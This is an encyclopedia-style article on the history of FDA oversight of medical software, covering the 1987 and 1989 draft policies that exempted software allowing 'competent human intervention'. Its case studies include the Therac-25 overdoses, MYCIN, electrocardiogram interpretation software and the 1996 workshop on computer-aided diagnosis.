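# FDA Oversight of Medical Software and the Competent Human Intervention Exemption

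## Device law and the arrival of medical software, 1976 to 1986

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device is broad enough to include computer programs. Some of these programs control a machine, such as a pacemaker or a radiation source, while others only give clinicians information or advice. In 1987 the agency published a draft policy, which *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* summarizes, that would have exempted software from several device requirements if it allowed for "competent human intervention". This meant that a qualified person could check the output and correct it before it affected a patient. The FDA never finalized the policy, but a similar idea entered federal law in 2016. This idea depends on the assumption that people who can check a computer's output will catch its mistakes in practice.

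### The law of 1976

Federal law had no provisions on devices before 1938, according to a 1975 U.S. Senate report. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 let the FDA seize adulterated or misbranded devices and take their makers to court, but only once the products were on sale, and the agency had to prove its case against each one. Leflar (1989), in *Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation*, cites the Diapulse, a heat-generating machine whose sellers promoted it for more than a hundred therapeutic purposes without valid evidence. The FDA first acted against it in 1965 and was still seeking injunctions well into the 1970s. In 1970 a government study group, the Cooper Committee, cited 10,000 injuries and 751 deaths from devices in the previous ten years and recommended a new system. Congress adopted much of the committee's plan in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

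Under the Act, a device is an instrument, machine, "contrivance" or similar article, or a part or accessory of one, intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the structure or function of the body. Products that work chemically, as drugs do, are not devices. The list did not include software, but Harvey Rudolph, an official who spoke at a public workshop (FDA, 1996), explained that much software is covered as a component or accessory of another device, and that the rest probably counts as a "contrivance".

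Whether a product is a medical device depends more on what its maker offers it for, which lawyers call its intended use, than on how it works. Regulators judge intended use largely from labeling and advertising. The device lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson (2013) wrote that clients describe every element of a design to him and then ask whether it is a medical device, and that he usually has no idea, because the answer depends mainly on the uses they intend to promote. A spreadsheet program sold for bookkeeping is not a device, but software that does the same arithmetic can be one if it is sold to hospitals for calculating drug doses.

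Congress told the FDA to sort devices into three classes by risk. Class I holds simple products such as tongue depressors, for which "general controls" on adulteration, labeling, manufacturing practice and reporting are enough. For class II, which includes X-ray machines and bone-conduction hearing aids, the FDA was to write mandatory performance standards. Class III holds the riskiest devices, which need premarket approval.

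Some of these requirements are much more demanding than others. To register, a firm tells the FDA who it is and where it makes devices, and to list, it names those devices. Neither step involves a judgment on whether the product works. Premarket notification, called 510(k) after its section of the Act, does involve such a judgment. Before selling a new device, the firm must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Premarket approval is far more demanding, because the maker must prove with data that the device itself is safe and effective. Congress also wanted outside advisers to review the evidence in open meetings and the agency to publish a summary of it.

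A new kind of device that reached the market after May 28, 1976, fell into class III automatically unless the FDA reclassified it or found it equivalent to an older product. Almost all manufacturers therefore entered the market by showing equivalence. Leflar found that the FDA had, out of public view, sent the vast majority of new models through notification, including most of those in the highest-risk class. He thought this unlawful, but conceded that the statute was in some respects unworkable and that the agency's shortcut was fairly efficient. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1983), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already reported that seven years after the amendments, the FDA had not finished classifying devices and had issued no performance standards. In practice, the agency regulated most class II devices much like class I products such as tongue depressors.

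All of these duties come from a statute, which only Congress can change. The agency writes regulations under a statute, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments, and they bind firms as law. Guidance states how the FDA reads the law, but firms may take a different approach. In a notice about one of its documents on software testing, for example, the FDA accepted any alternative that satisfied the statute and the regulations. Under enforcement discretion, a legal requirement stays in place but the agency chooses not to enforce it. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) separates software that is not a device from low-risk software that may well be a device but for which the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements. A firm that makes the second kind still has a legal duty, and the FDA can reverse its decision not to enforce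 that duty more easily than it can repeal a regulation.

Every device has to meet every requirement unless a regulation specifically exempts it, as Rudolph told the 1996 workshop. Applying this rule rigorously to all medical software would have put "a tremendous burden on both the Agency and on the medical community", so the FDA had to distinguish the programs that needed federal review from the rest.

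### Programs that advise and programs that act

*Advancing digital health* notes that medical technology was still largely analog when Congress passed the amendments. But researchers had been building medical expert systems, programs that *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* describes as a store of specialist knowledge together with a set of IF-THEN rules. An early one, CASNET, gave advice on diagnosing and treating glaucoma.

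The best known was MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s that dealt with bacterial infections. It had about 500 rules, according to *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board*. The physician answered a series of questions, some of them yes-or-no, and the program listed the possible bacteria in order of probability. One of its rules was that if the organism is Gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory stain), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7 out of 1, that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN chained its rules, so a conclusion about the organism could be used in other rules about which antibiotic to give.

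A physician could compare MYCIN's list with the laboratory's findings and choose to ignore it before anything happened to the patient. Software inside a pacemaker acts on the patient without that review. *The wizard behind the curtain*, an essay that treats programmers as a kind of health care provider, draws this contrast and points out that autonomous software has no human intermediary and ultimately determines the treatment.

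The same essay also argues that an advisory program can still cause harm and is different from a textbook. Readers of a textbook must apply its facts to the patient themselves, whereas an expert system draws a conclusion from the patient's own symptoms and test results, generally by steps the user cannot see. This overstates how hidden MYCIN's reasoning was, since the program could display the rules behind a conclusion if the physician asked. But nothing in the 1976 law required other programs to do the same, and a clinician who sees only the conclusion has much less to check.

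Much software fell between MYCIN and the pacemaker. In 1997 testimony, the FDA listed chips built into devices, software that controls a device or records data from it, and separate programs that process patient data to reach a diagnosis or aid therapy. A program that plans radiation treatment has no direct contact with the patient, and a physicist can in principle recalculate its figures. But if nobody does, an error in those figures affects the treatment just as an error in the radiation machine would.

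### How software became a problem for the FDA

Two years before its general audit, GAO sent the FDA's commissioner a letter, *Software Used in Medical Devices Needs Better Controls* (1981), which drew on 78 reports of unreliable computerized devices between June 1976 and August 1979. GAO staff looked closely at 24 of the reports and found software problems in 13, involving seven devices. Makers had recalled nearly 1,500 units of four of those devices. These numbers do not give a failure rate. GAO did not explain how it chose the 24 cases, and it relied on manufacturers, FDA staff and clinicians for the causes. It suspected that the true total was much larger because fear of lawsuits discouraged makers and hospitals from reporting problems. The official who ran the FDA's reporting system guessed that nine problems went unreported for every one reported.

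GAO's two main examples both concern software that informed a clinician. The first was a program in a blood gas analyzer, which measures gases such as oxygen in a patient's blood. The program adjusted certain results for body temperature. Two consultants to the manufacturer judged this correction inappropriate, and an FDA report warned that relying on it could lead to too much or too little medication. The manufacturer recalled 885 machines. The second was a program that interpreted electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. After a doctor at one hospital complained that it was "unreliable and full of diagnostic errors", colleagues there checked its diagnoses and found minor errors in 30 percent and major errors in 5 percent, but did not define either term.

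Both examples offer some support for relying on human review. Scientists who used the analyzer noticed the bad correction and complained, and cardiogram readers could compare the program's diagnosis with the tracing and see that the diagnosis was wrong. But these examples are known because somebody caught the errors, and GAO also heard from people who doubted that users were so alert. The chairman of a medical physicists' task group on radiation software said there was too much tendency in the United States for "everyone to depend on what comes out of the computer as correct". His group's preliminary tests had already found a bug in one treatment-planning package.

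GAO thought the official remedy, performance standards, was hopeless. The FDA had provisionally put 1,200 types of device in class II, and each type needed its own standard. Each standard required five notices in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and could take five to ten years, by which time software would have changed. GAO suggested instead that makers, outside bodies or the FDA itself might certify that a program had been validated, and that labels might disclose "the general logic and assumptions" in its design. Such labels would have given clinicians some of what they needed to check a program themselves.

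When GAO wrote, the FDA had just set up a task group on computers and software as medical devices. GAO urged it to look for alternatives to standards and to involve the industry and the medical profession. The government printed the group's reports in 1983. The subject had already drawn some public interest, with an article on FDA regulation of computerized devices appearing in the computer magazine *Byte* in September 1982. Congress returned to the subject on April 21, 1986, when an oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology held a hearing whose record the U.S. House of Representatives published as *Information technologies in the health care system* (1986). Ten days before the hearing, a computer-controlled radiation machine at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, had given a patient a fatal overdose, the second there in three weeks.

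### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator for treating tumors, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were in use, five of them in the United States. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdose or its complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and government files.

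The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumors, it fired an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tumors, it used a beam current about a hundred times stronger, with a metal target to turn the electrons into X-rays and a filter to even them out. A turntable rotated the right equipment into place. The main danger was firing the stronger current with the wrong equipment in the beam's path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software to do the checking. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number, and excluded programming errors.

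On March 21, 1986, the operator at Tyler made a common slip, typing "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor back up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready. But the program needed about eight seconds to set the magnets and did not register edits for most of that time. Her correction moved the turntable to the electron position, while the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays.

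The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped almost at once and showed "Malfunction 54", a code that the center's manuals did not explain, along with a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report later simulations that put the dose he received at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimeter across. He died five months later.

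The operator could not have stopped the first beam, however competent she was. She had read the screen, found her own mistake and fixed it, as a human check should, but the harm was over before she could have reacted. She had time to stop before she pressed the key again, but the display had told her that the patient had received too little radiation, and her experience agreed with the display. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. A person can intervene usefully only with enough time before the harm and accurate information during that time. Therac-25 is usually cited as an example of too little time, but the bad information also contributed to the harm.

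It also misled specialists who had weeks to think. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff considered the machine as a possible cause but ruled it out, partly because AECL had claimed that recent modifications improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burns.

The Therac-20 had the same software error, but it was only a nuisance there because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his center's machine tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, and he traced the failures to unusual sequences of editing at the console. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, since complex software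 will always have another bug. They also warn against blaming the accidents on a single coding error. The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 supports that warning, because it came from a different flaw that AECL's repairs had not fixed.

The FDA had cleared the Therac-25 on premarket notification alone. Fu (2011), in *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, questions whether a hardware function can ever be a fair basis of comparison for the same function in software. A nail that is slightly too long still works, but one wrong keystroke that enters minutes instead of hours on an infusion pump can deliver a drug at 60 times the intended rate. Correct doses at two settings also don't guarantee a correct dose at a setting in between.

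Reports were slow to reach the agency too. The rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and the FDA seems to have learned of the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, only after the Texas health department told it about the Tyler deaths. AECL's first remedy was a letter telling users to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its switch. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger. It declared the machine defective on May 2, 1986, and spent more than a year arguing with the company over a corrective plan. Leveson and Turner found this response impressive given the agency's limited experience with computerized devices, and they credit the FDA with extending its procedures to software afterwards. The FDA had begun that work before the accidents, though, and its task group was by then five years old.

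AECL's plan eventually included more than 20 changes, among them a new circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes already planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the January 1987 overdose in Yakima if they had been made to the machine there in time.

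## The 1987 and 1989 draft policies and how the exemption worked

On September 25, 1987, eight months after the last Therac-25 overdose, the FDA announced a draft policy on computer products in the Federal Register. According to *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), this was the agency's first official statement that it intended to treat some standalone medical software as devices. Software that was part of a device, such as the program inside a pacemaker, would also count as a device. The FDA claimed authority over all this software but proposed to exempt much of it from oversight.

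### How the draft sorted software

The table follows the order of the categories in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*.

| Computer product | What the FDA would require of its maker |
|---|---|
| General-purpose articles | No registration, listing or premarket notification |
| Software that licensed practitioners make for their own practice | No registration, listing or premarket notification |
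| Software for teaching and nonclinical research | No registration, listing or premarket notification |
| Software that gives an opportunity for competent human intervention | No registration, listing or premarket notification |
| Software that excludes competent human intervention | Premarket notification |
| Software substantially equivalent to a product already on sale | Premarket notification |
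| Software that fits none of these descriptions | Premarket approval |

Section 510 of the Act requires device makers to register, and it places the duties of listing and notification on firms that have to register, so a firm exempt from registration is exempt from all three. Section 510 already exempted licensed practitioners who made devices solely for their own practice, and people who made them solely for research or teaching and not for sale. An FDA regulation from the 1970s exempted makers of general-purpose articles, such as laboratory equipment, if they did not promote them for medical uses. The first three rows of the table are therefore old exceptions applied to a new kind of product. The exemption for competent human intervention had no such precedent in section 510.

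A single advertisement could turn a general-purpose article into a medical device. *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software* (Horn, 1991) summarized a meeting at which the FDA explained its rules to device manufacturers. In one example, a mainframe manufacturer had advertised that a certain hospital could deliver superior care because it used the company's machines. This medical claim made the mainframe a device. In theory, the company then had to file a premarket notification, pass an inspection and demonstrate that its computer improved medical care, but Horn wrote that in practice such a company gets a phone call telling it to stop running the ad.

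The exceptions for practitioners and teachers also depended on how people used a program. A physician could write software to calculate doses in her own clinic without telling the FDA, but if she began selling it to other clinics, she counted as a manufacturer. A program that simulated patients for medical students was exempt as teaching software, but it lost that exemption if the publisher began offering it for use with real patients.

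A maker whose software left no room for human intervention could get through notification only if something substantially equivalent was already on sale. Otherwise, the software needed premarket approval. The table's categories could overlap. A program might give a physician every chance to check its output and also be equivalent to a device that had gone through notification, in which case one row exempts it and another requires a filing. Someone reading the table from the top would stop at the exemption, but FDA reviewers did not always do so, as the electrocardiogram example below illustrates.

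New kinds of products raised the same difficulty. In 1995, the FDA approved the first two computerized devices for evaluating Pap smears, the slides of cells that laboratories examine for signs of cervical cancer. It approved them only for rescreening slides that a person had already examined under a microscope and called negative, but it still required both to go through premarket approval. The earlier human examination did not protect against the device's own mistakes. If the device missed an abnormal slide, the negative result stood and nobody had a new reason to check the slide again.

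### Whether exempt software was still a device

A product needs an exemption from device requirements only if it is a device. An expert system sold for diagnosing infections was a device because of its intended use, and passing the human intervention test did not change that. Passing the test exempted the maker from three duties. It did not exempt the maker from the prohibitions on adulterated and misbranded devices, the rules on manufacturing practice, or the duty to report injuries.

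These remaining duties were weaker in practice, because registration is how the FDA learns that a firm exists and where to inspect it. According to Horn's account of the 1991 meeting, inspectors had recently cited a drug maker over a personal computer that ran a statistics program for a process improvement project. The computer neither controlled manufacturing nor determined the quality of any product, but the inspectors objected that nobody backed it up regularly and that the company had no documented procedure for managing disk space. Drug makers expect inspections, but a company selling an exempt diagnostic program could have had equally poor records without the FDA knowing that it was in business.

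The exemption also had no legal force of its own. According to the FDA's (1996) summary of its January workshop on computer-aided diagnosis, Harvey Rudolph said that no software policy existed, although there had been a "draft" for several years. The agency still had to decide on appropriate exemptions and write classification regulations to put them into effect. Until it did, the maker of an expert system had to meet every requirement that the draft would have lifted. Under the Act, a device is misbranded if its maker has not registered or has not filed a required notification. A company that relied on the 1987 draft was therefore, strictly speaking, selling a misbranded device and depended on the FDA choosing not to act, which is now called enforcement discretion.

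The draft departed even further from the statute for new kinds of programs. By law, a diagnostic program with no equivalent fell into class III by default and needed premarket approval, even if a physician would check all its output. The draft would have exempted its maker from the filing that the FDA normally used to look for an equivalent.

Vincent Brannigan, a professor of consumer economics at the University of Maryland, disputed that all of this software was a device. He told the House hearing of April 1986 that FDA staff seemed to think of software as "some kind of new bedpan" because they did not want to create a separate program for something so unlike their other products. According to Kim, Brannigan accepted that software inside a device was part of that device. But he argued that the statutory definition did not fit a program that evaluates patients from stored data and algorithms,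 because the program does not itself examine or treat anybody. He cited an unpublished 1982 decision by a federal court in Michigan, which found that items that only transfer information were not devices.

If Brannigan was right, a standalone program like MYCIN needed no exemption, because the FDA had no authority over it. The wording of the Act partly supports each reading. Its definition of a device lists instruments, machines, implants and similar articles, all physical things. But it also covers articles intended for use in diagnosis, which is what a medical expert system is for, and it does not require them to touch the patient. The FDA's reading also had a practical advantage for the agency, because it could withdraw the exemption if an exempted program began to harm patients, which would not have been possible if the program had never been a device.

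### The revision of 1989

The FDA issued a new version, titled "FDA Policy for the Regulation of Computer Products", on November 13, 1989. In its 2019 guidance on mobile apps, the FDA described the 1989 policy as a general statement of how it planned to determine whether a computer-based product was a device and, if so, how to regulate it. The revision kept the human intervention test. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* describes it as a reiteration of the 1987 draft, and Kim describes it as an update. Neither mentions a new rule for advisory software.

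The second version did not become final either and became known as the "Draft Software Policy", but the agency worked from it for many years. According to *Roadblocks on the Medical Superhighway?*, an article in MD+DI, a trade magazine for device makers, FDA software policy still rested on the 1987 and 1989 drafts in 1996. Rudolph's statement that no policy existed is compatible with this, because he was describing the legal position. In practice, a software company deciding whether to file had only the drafts to go by.

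Between the two versions, in September 1988, the FDA also drafted guidance for its own reviewers on computer-controlled devices, which did have to go through review. Human checking could lighten the review of these devices but did not exempt them from it. Horn describes how reviewers at the time of the 1991 meeting sorted notifications by the harm a failure could do. His example of a minor hazard is a machine for measuring urinary function, consisting of a funnel, a flask, a scale and a computer. It could hardly injure anyone directly, and a wrong reading was unlikely to lead to a harmful misdiagnosis because many other measurements and "human interventions" would come before any decision. The reviewer would probably accept a detailed development plan and sound testing methods. His example of a major hazard is the remote programmer for a pacemaker, whose failure could kill the patient directly.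 For that device, reviewers examined all the test results in detail and required a thorough hazard analysis.

Horn was an attendee writing for an online forum on computer risks, and he misdates the 1938 Act by two years, so his summary is not a precise statement of the rules. If its outline is right, though, the FDA treated human review in two different ways. The maker of the urology machine had to file and could cite later human checks as one reason the risk was low. The maker of a standalone advisory program could use the same argument to avoid filing, so nobody at the FDA would examine whether the checks were likely to happen.

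### Why the FDA wanted to stand back

Frank Young, the FDA's commissioner, presented the agency's policy on medical software to physicians in a 1987 article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Many of his readers would use the software, some were writing it, and the policy relied on them to catch the software's mistakes.

Part of the case for restraint was a comparison with textbooks. The FDA does not review medical textbooks before publication, even though a misprinted dose can kill a patient. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré et al., 2018) describes a long-standing FDA position that software is free of regulation if it carries out "library" functions, which means storing, retrieving and disseminating information, as textbooks and journals traditionally do. It is hard to explain why a table of doses on a screen should need a filing when a physician may act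 on the same table in print without federal review.

The comparison is weaker for an expert system, because it produces its own conclusion about the patient. The human intervention test stretched the comparison to cover such programs. A physician who can still reject the program's conclusion is somewhat like a reader who has found a relevant passage and has to decide whether it fits the patient.

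Respect for medical judgment also supported the exemption. The states license physicians, while the FDA regulates products. A physician who asks a colleague, reads a journal or consults a program and then decides on a treatment is practicing medicine. Thorogood and colleagues note that device regulation covers neither information alone nor the exercise of clinical judgment. If the FDA had required approval for every program that offered a physician an opinion, it would have come close to supervising the judgment itself. This argument assumes that physicians exercise judgment rather than simply adopting the program's advice.

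The FDA also had too few people for the job. It was already behind in classifying devices, and the many small medical programs written for the new personal computers would have added greatly to the burden Rudolph described.

These reasons do not all support the same rule. An agency short of staff would want to exempt software that can do little harm, whether or not anyone checks it, while an agency that defers to physicians would exempt software that a physician checks, even if a mistake could be fatal. The 1987 draft followed the second approach. A program that advised on treating meningitis was exempt if a competent person could intervene, just like one that advised on treating athlete's foot.

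### Four products under the rule

A cardiology textbook on a disk is the easiest product to classify. It stores information and retrieves it on request, which is a library function, so the publisher has nothing to file. Suppose the publisher adds a page where the physician types in a patient's symptoms and the program returns ten chapters, ranked by how well they match. That is arguably still retrieval. If the publisher then changes the heading on the results from "relevant chapters" to "likely diagnoses", the calculation stays the same, but the product is now offered for diagnosis. It has probably become a device, and its exemption depends on the physician's ability to check the list.

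Developers have good reason to keep their software on the library side of this line. Thorogood and colleagues found that people who build tools for sharing genetic data tend to deny that their tools interpret anything and describe them as a "bridge" to the scientific literature. The FDA makes a similar distinction for genetic variant databases whose operators seek its recognition. Such a database may include statements that a variant is clinically significant, but it should not recommend a diagnosis or treatment.

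The FDA devised the exemption for products such as programs that list likely diagnoses. Thorogood and colleagues quote agency wording that applies the competent human intervention test specifically to expert systems. A physician using MYCIN had time to disagree with it and had the laboratory's findings as independent evidence. Under the 1987 categories, the maker of a commercial program that worked this way would not have had to register with the FDA, list the program or notify the agency.

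Small changes to the product make the answer much less certain. The test required only an "opportunity" for intervention, not actual intervention. A program that displays five diseases and no reasons still gives the physician an opportunity to reject all five, and nothing in the category required the maker to explain the list. The law Congress passed in 2016 requires more on this point. The word "competent" is also ambiguous. A family doctor is competent in that she has a license, but she may know little about the rare metabolic disorder at the top of the list. A physician can also assess the diseases on the list more easily than she can notice that the right one is missing. If the maker sold the same program to patients, there might be no competent person involved.

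FDA officials did not apply the exemption as broadly as its wording allowed. At the 1996 workshop, the FDA scientist David Brown defined computer-aided diagnosis devices as products that take over some of the decision making physicians used to do, and called them "decision support products". Rudolph told the same audience that these systems needed premarket review because they either were accessories to other devices or had a significant impact on patient care. A program that lists diagnoses fits Brown's definition but also passes the 1987 test, so its maker could have drawn opposite conclusions from the draft and the workshop about whether a filing was necessary.

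When software for interpreting electrocardiograms was built into an electrocardiograph, the manufacturer had to file a notification for the whole machine, because the FDA already regulated electrocardiographs. The machine measures features of the tracing and applies an algorithm to reach an interpretation, such as a suspected heart attack. On its own, the software would seem to meet the test of competent human intervention, because a cardiologist can overrule it.

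Mark Massi, who worked in the FDA's division for cardiovascular devices, told the workshop that reviewers worried less about an algorithm's performance if it used traditional measurements and an appropriate physician reread the tracing. They could not count on this because the general clinical community used the machines, so they routinely asked for performance statistics on every interpretation the software could give. Massi added that "in rare cases" they had found that a standalone package was not an accessory to any classified device and had exempted it from notification. The same algorithm might therefore get a detailed review inside the machine and none as a separate product, although the physician would have the same tracing to check it against. The reviewers' request for statistics also suggests that they did not think the presence of a doctor was enough. A general practitioner can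 disagree with the software's interpretation but is less likely than a cardiologist to see that it is wrong.

Massi was more worried about software that processes the signal further and produces figures the user cannot verify. His example was heart rate variability analysis. A physician can look at a tracing and judge whether the computer has correctly called it abnormal, but usually cannot tell by eye whether a statistic computed from hundreds of heartbeats is right. The physician can literally intervene by ignoring the number, but has no basis for deciding when to do so.

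The last product is a pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and sets the insulin dose by itself. No one checks the dose before the pump delivers it, so the software excludes competent human intervention. The maker has to file a notification if an equivalent pump is already on sale and seek premarket approval if there is none. A stop button would not clearly make the pump exempt, because a nurse, like the operator of the Therac-25, might learn of a mistake only after the dose had gone in.

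If the pump instead displays a proposed dose and waits for a nurse to confirm it, she can intervene, but the maker still has to file because the software is a component of the pump. If the company sells the dosing program separately, for a desktop computer, and the nurse types its answer into an ordinary pump, the program looks exempt. How much protection she provides depends on the calculation. If the order is for 0.1 milligrams per kilogram and the child weighs 20 kilograms, the dose is 2 milligrams, and she has a fair chance of noticing if the screen shows 20 instead. If the program adjusts the dose using an estimate of how quickly the child's kidneys clear the drug, she cannot redo the arithmetic in her head. The draft's category does not distinguish between the two programs.

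Much then depended on what the maker told the user to do. Horn reports that the status of hospital and laboratory information systems was still an open issue in 1991. A system whose failure could lead to a wrong record and then to a death might belong in class III, depending on what other safeguards existed and whether the label required them. A maker could therefore improve its position by writing on the label that a clinician must check every result. According to Horn, companies that sold databases for tracking blood donations had not realized that their products were devices, and the FDA had by then closed about a third of these companies and recalled their software. A technician reading a donor's record on such a system could, in principle, have stopped a unit of blood from going out, but she could not have detected an error in the record by looking at the bag.

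## Disputes over the test and the failure to replace it, 1988 to 2005

FDA officials soon faced the problem that a person might be able to overrule a computer but lack grounds for doing so. In May 1988, about eight months after the first draft appeared, Karla Harby reported in the Journal of Nuclear Medicine that even the agency admitted the meaning of competent human intervention was "still evolving". Her readers worked with scanners whose software the FDA already regulated as part of the machine, so the draft changed little for them. A representative of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade group, said the draft gave the agency "a hunting license, but they already had that". The exemption mattered more for products whose output a physician reads before anything happens to the patient, and two of these were giving the officials trouble.

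### What a physician needs in order to intervene

One example was a computer that compresses medical images to send them over the telephone, so the image that arrives has less detail than the original. If the compression has smoothed away a hairline fracture, even an excellent radiologist with plenty of time will see a healthy bone, and without the original she can't know that anything is missing. The FDA asked whether such a physician is competent to intervene, and what data she would need. A warning about lost detail would help a little, because she could ask for the original whenever a finding looked doubtful, but it wouldn't help her find the missing fracture if nothing in the image looked doubtful.

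In 2008 the FDA proposed requiring makers of systems that pass along data from medical devices to file a premarket notification if the system compressed data irreversibly. It dropped the requirement in *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011), after considering comments and reviewing how such systems use compression.

The other example was an expert system that gives a physician a list of probable diagnoses. Officials asked whether it gives her enough data to intervene if the list is wrong. Suppose the program ranks a kidney disease first because somebody mistyped a laboratory value. She may notice the error if the screen shows which findings counted toward the diagnosis, but if it shows only the name of the disease, she has to work out the diagnosis again herself and the program has saved her no work. The draft required only an opportunity for intervention, which she has either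 way. By asking about data, the officials were considering a stricter test than the one they had published.

Harold Schoolman, a deputy director of the National Library of Medicine, which supported research on medical computing, told Harby that if an expert can intelligently interpret a program's output, the validity of that interpretation is a scientific issue and not a regulatory one. If users accept the output "on faith", he said, the argument for regulation becomes much stronger, and it is compelling when a patient's health is at stake.

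This account of the problem is better than the draft's because it considers what users do with the output as well as what they could do. It is also much harder to apply. A cardiologist may interpret a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram, while a general practitioner may accept the same reading without question, as may the cardiologist at the end of a long shift. An agency that reviews a product before its sale can see what the screen displays but can only guess how people will use that information.

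Harby also described a case in which a physician did catch a machine's error. Howard Dworkin, the chief of nuclear medicine at a hospital in Royal Oak, Michigan, had a new gamma camera, which makes images from radioactive tracers in the body. Occasionally it paired the front view of one patient with the back view of another. Dworkin first noticed the problem in January 1988, when a patient's images showed broken ribs from the front and none from the back. The manufacturer replaced circuit boards and software, but then "another pair of feet popped up", and it eventually replaced the whole instrument. Nobody found out whether the fault was in the hardware or the software.

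Dworkin caught the error because the two views contradicted each other. If both patients' ribs had been healthy, or if the fracture had been too faint to see in either view, the mixed pair would have looked like an ordinary scan. His experience supports the idea that clinicians catch errors, but it does not show how many mismatched scans went unnoticed before this one. As he pointed out, physicians choose treatments based on bone scans, so a missed mismatch could have led to the wrong therapy.

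### Doubts about what the FDA could handle

Several of the people Harby interviewed thought the agency had taken on more than it could do. Vincent Brannigan, who had told Congress in 1986 that much of this software was not a device, said he didn't think officials had "faced up to the need for resources to do the task". Michael Gemignani, a computer scientist and lawyer at the University of Maine, said regulating software would be "one hell of a thing to do". There was already too much complex medical software for reviewers to evaluate by hand, and nobody can test a long program under every possible condition.

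Hospitals also changed software after they bought it. When a physicist alters one feature, another may fail unexpectedly, and the hospital is no longer using the version that the FDA reviewed. Edward Basile, a device lawyer who had worked at the FDA, said the agency's system did not accommodate such changes. Someone might have to certify the altered program again, but it was unclear how much alteration would require this.

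Gemignani himself suggested only that manufacturers test for the most common problems under reasonable conditions and that society accept the remaining risk, as it accepts the risk of plane crashes. He added that the FDA could license a program separately for each combination of computer and operating system. This conflicts with his worry about workload, since a program that ran on four computers under three operating systems would need twelve licenses.

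Manufacturers feared delays, and they feared even more that inspectors would let slip to competitors how their software worked. George Murray, who ran one of the FDA's device divisions, replied that the agency had kept trade secrets in other areas and that companies with sound methods would have little difficulty. He also said the FDA was considering matching its scrutiny to the hazard a malfunction posed to the patient. NEMA and another industry group offered to help write the policy, and the FDA accepted. The 1989 revision still kept the human intervention test, and the agency did not hold a public workshop on its software policy until 1996.

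### Rudolph's six criteria

By then the FDA had begun to receive applications for products that took over part of a diagnosis. FDA's *Medical Devices; Review of Computer-Aided Diagnostic Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1995) predicted more of them, and the agency wanted advice on how its reviewers should assess such products. At the workshop, on January 26, 1996, where Harvey Rudolph acknowledged that the agency had only a draft software policy, he also listed six criteria that seemed reasonable to him for judging how a product's failure would affect a patient. According to the FDA summary, they were:

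- the seriousness of the disease
- the time frame for using the information
- agreement with accepted medical practice
- the format of the data and its presentation
- whether recommendations were individualized or aggregate
- the clarity of the algorithm

Rudolph's list does not include competent human intervention, but several of its criteria are conditions for such intervention. A person needs time to intervene, which the Therac-25 operator did not have. She also needs data she can read and an algorithm clear enough that she can tell where it went wrong. Agreement with accepted practice helps too, because a physician can recognize a strange recommendation more easily if she knows the usual one. Seriousness, which the 1987 draft had ignored, is not a condition for intervention, but including it would have allowed the FDA to treat advice on meningitis differently from advice on athlete's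 foot.

The summary does not explain how he would have weighed the criteria against one another. A program that advises on chemotherapy might deal with a deadly disease, leave the oncologist a week to think and show every step of its reasoning. The seriousness of the disease is a reason to make the manufacturer file, the time and clarity are reasons not to, and the list alone doesn't settle which should prevail. The wording on individualized and aggregate recommendations is also unclear. It could distinguish advice about one patient from a general guideline, but Halasey (1996), in *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track*, took it to distinguish software that affects one patient, such as a surgical planning simulator, from software that affects many, such as a program that controls equipment in a reference laboratory.

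Another speaker, Roger Schneider, doubted that any single policy could work. He sorted diagnostic software by three types of design, three types of information base and four levels of certainty in the output, which gives 36 combinations. He argued that some systems would need extensive clinical trials, while engineering tests would be enough for others.

### Explanations or accuracy figures

In the afternoon, participants returned to the problem of the unexplained list. Several wanted software to explain how it reached a decision, so that the physician could judge the reliability of output that otherwise came from a "black box". Others thought this overly simplistic, because a program working on a difficult problem can rarely give a simple account of its reasoning. They suggested that users instead needed an indication of how accurate and consistent the software was.

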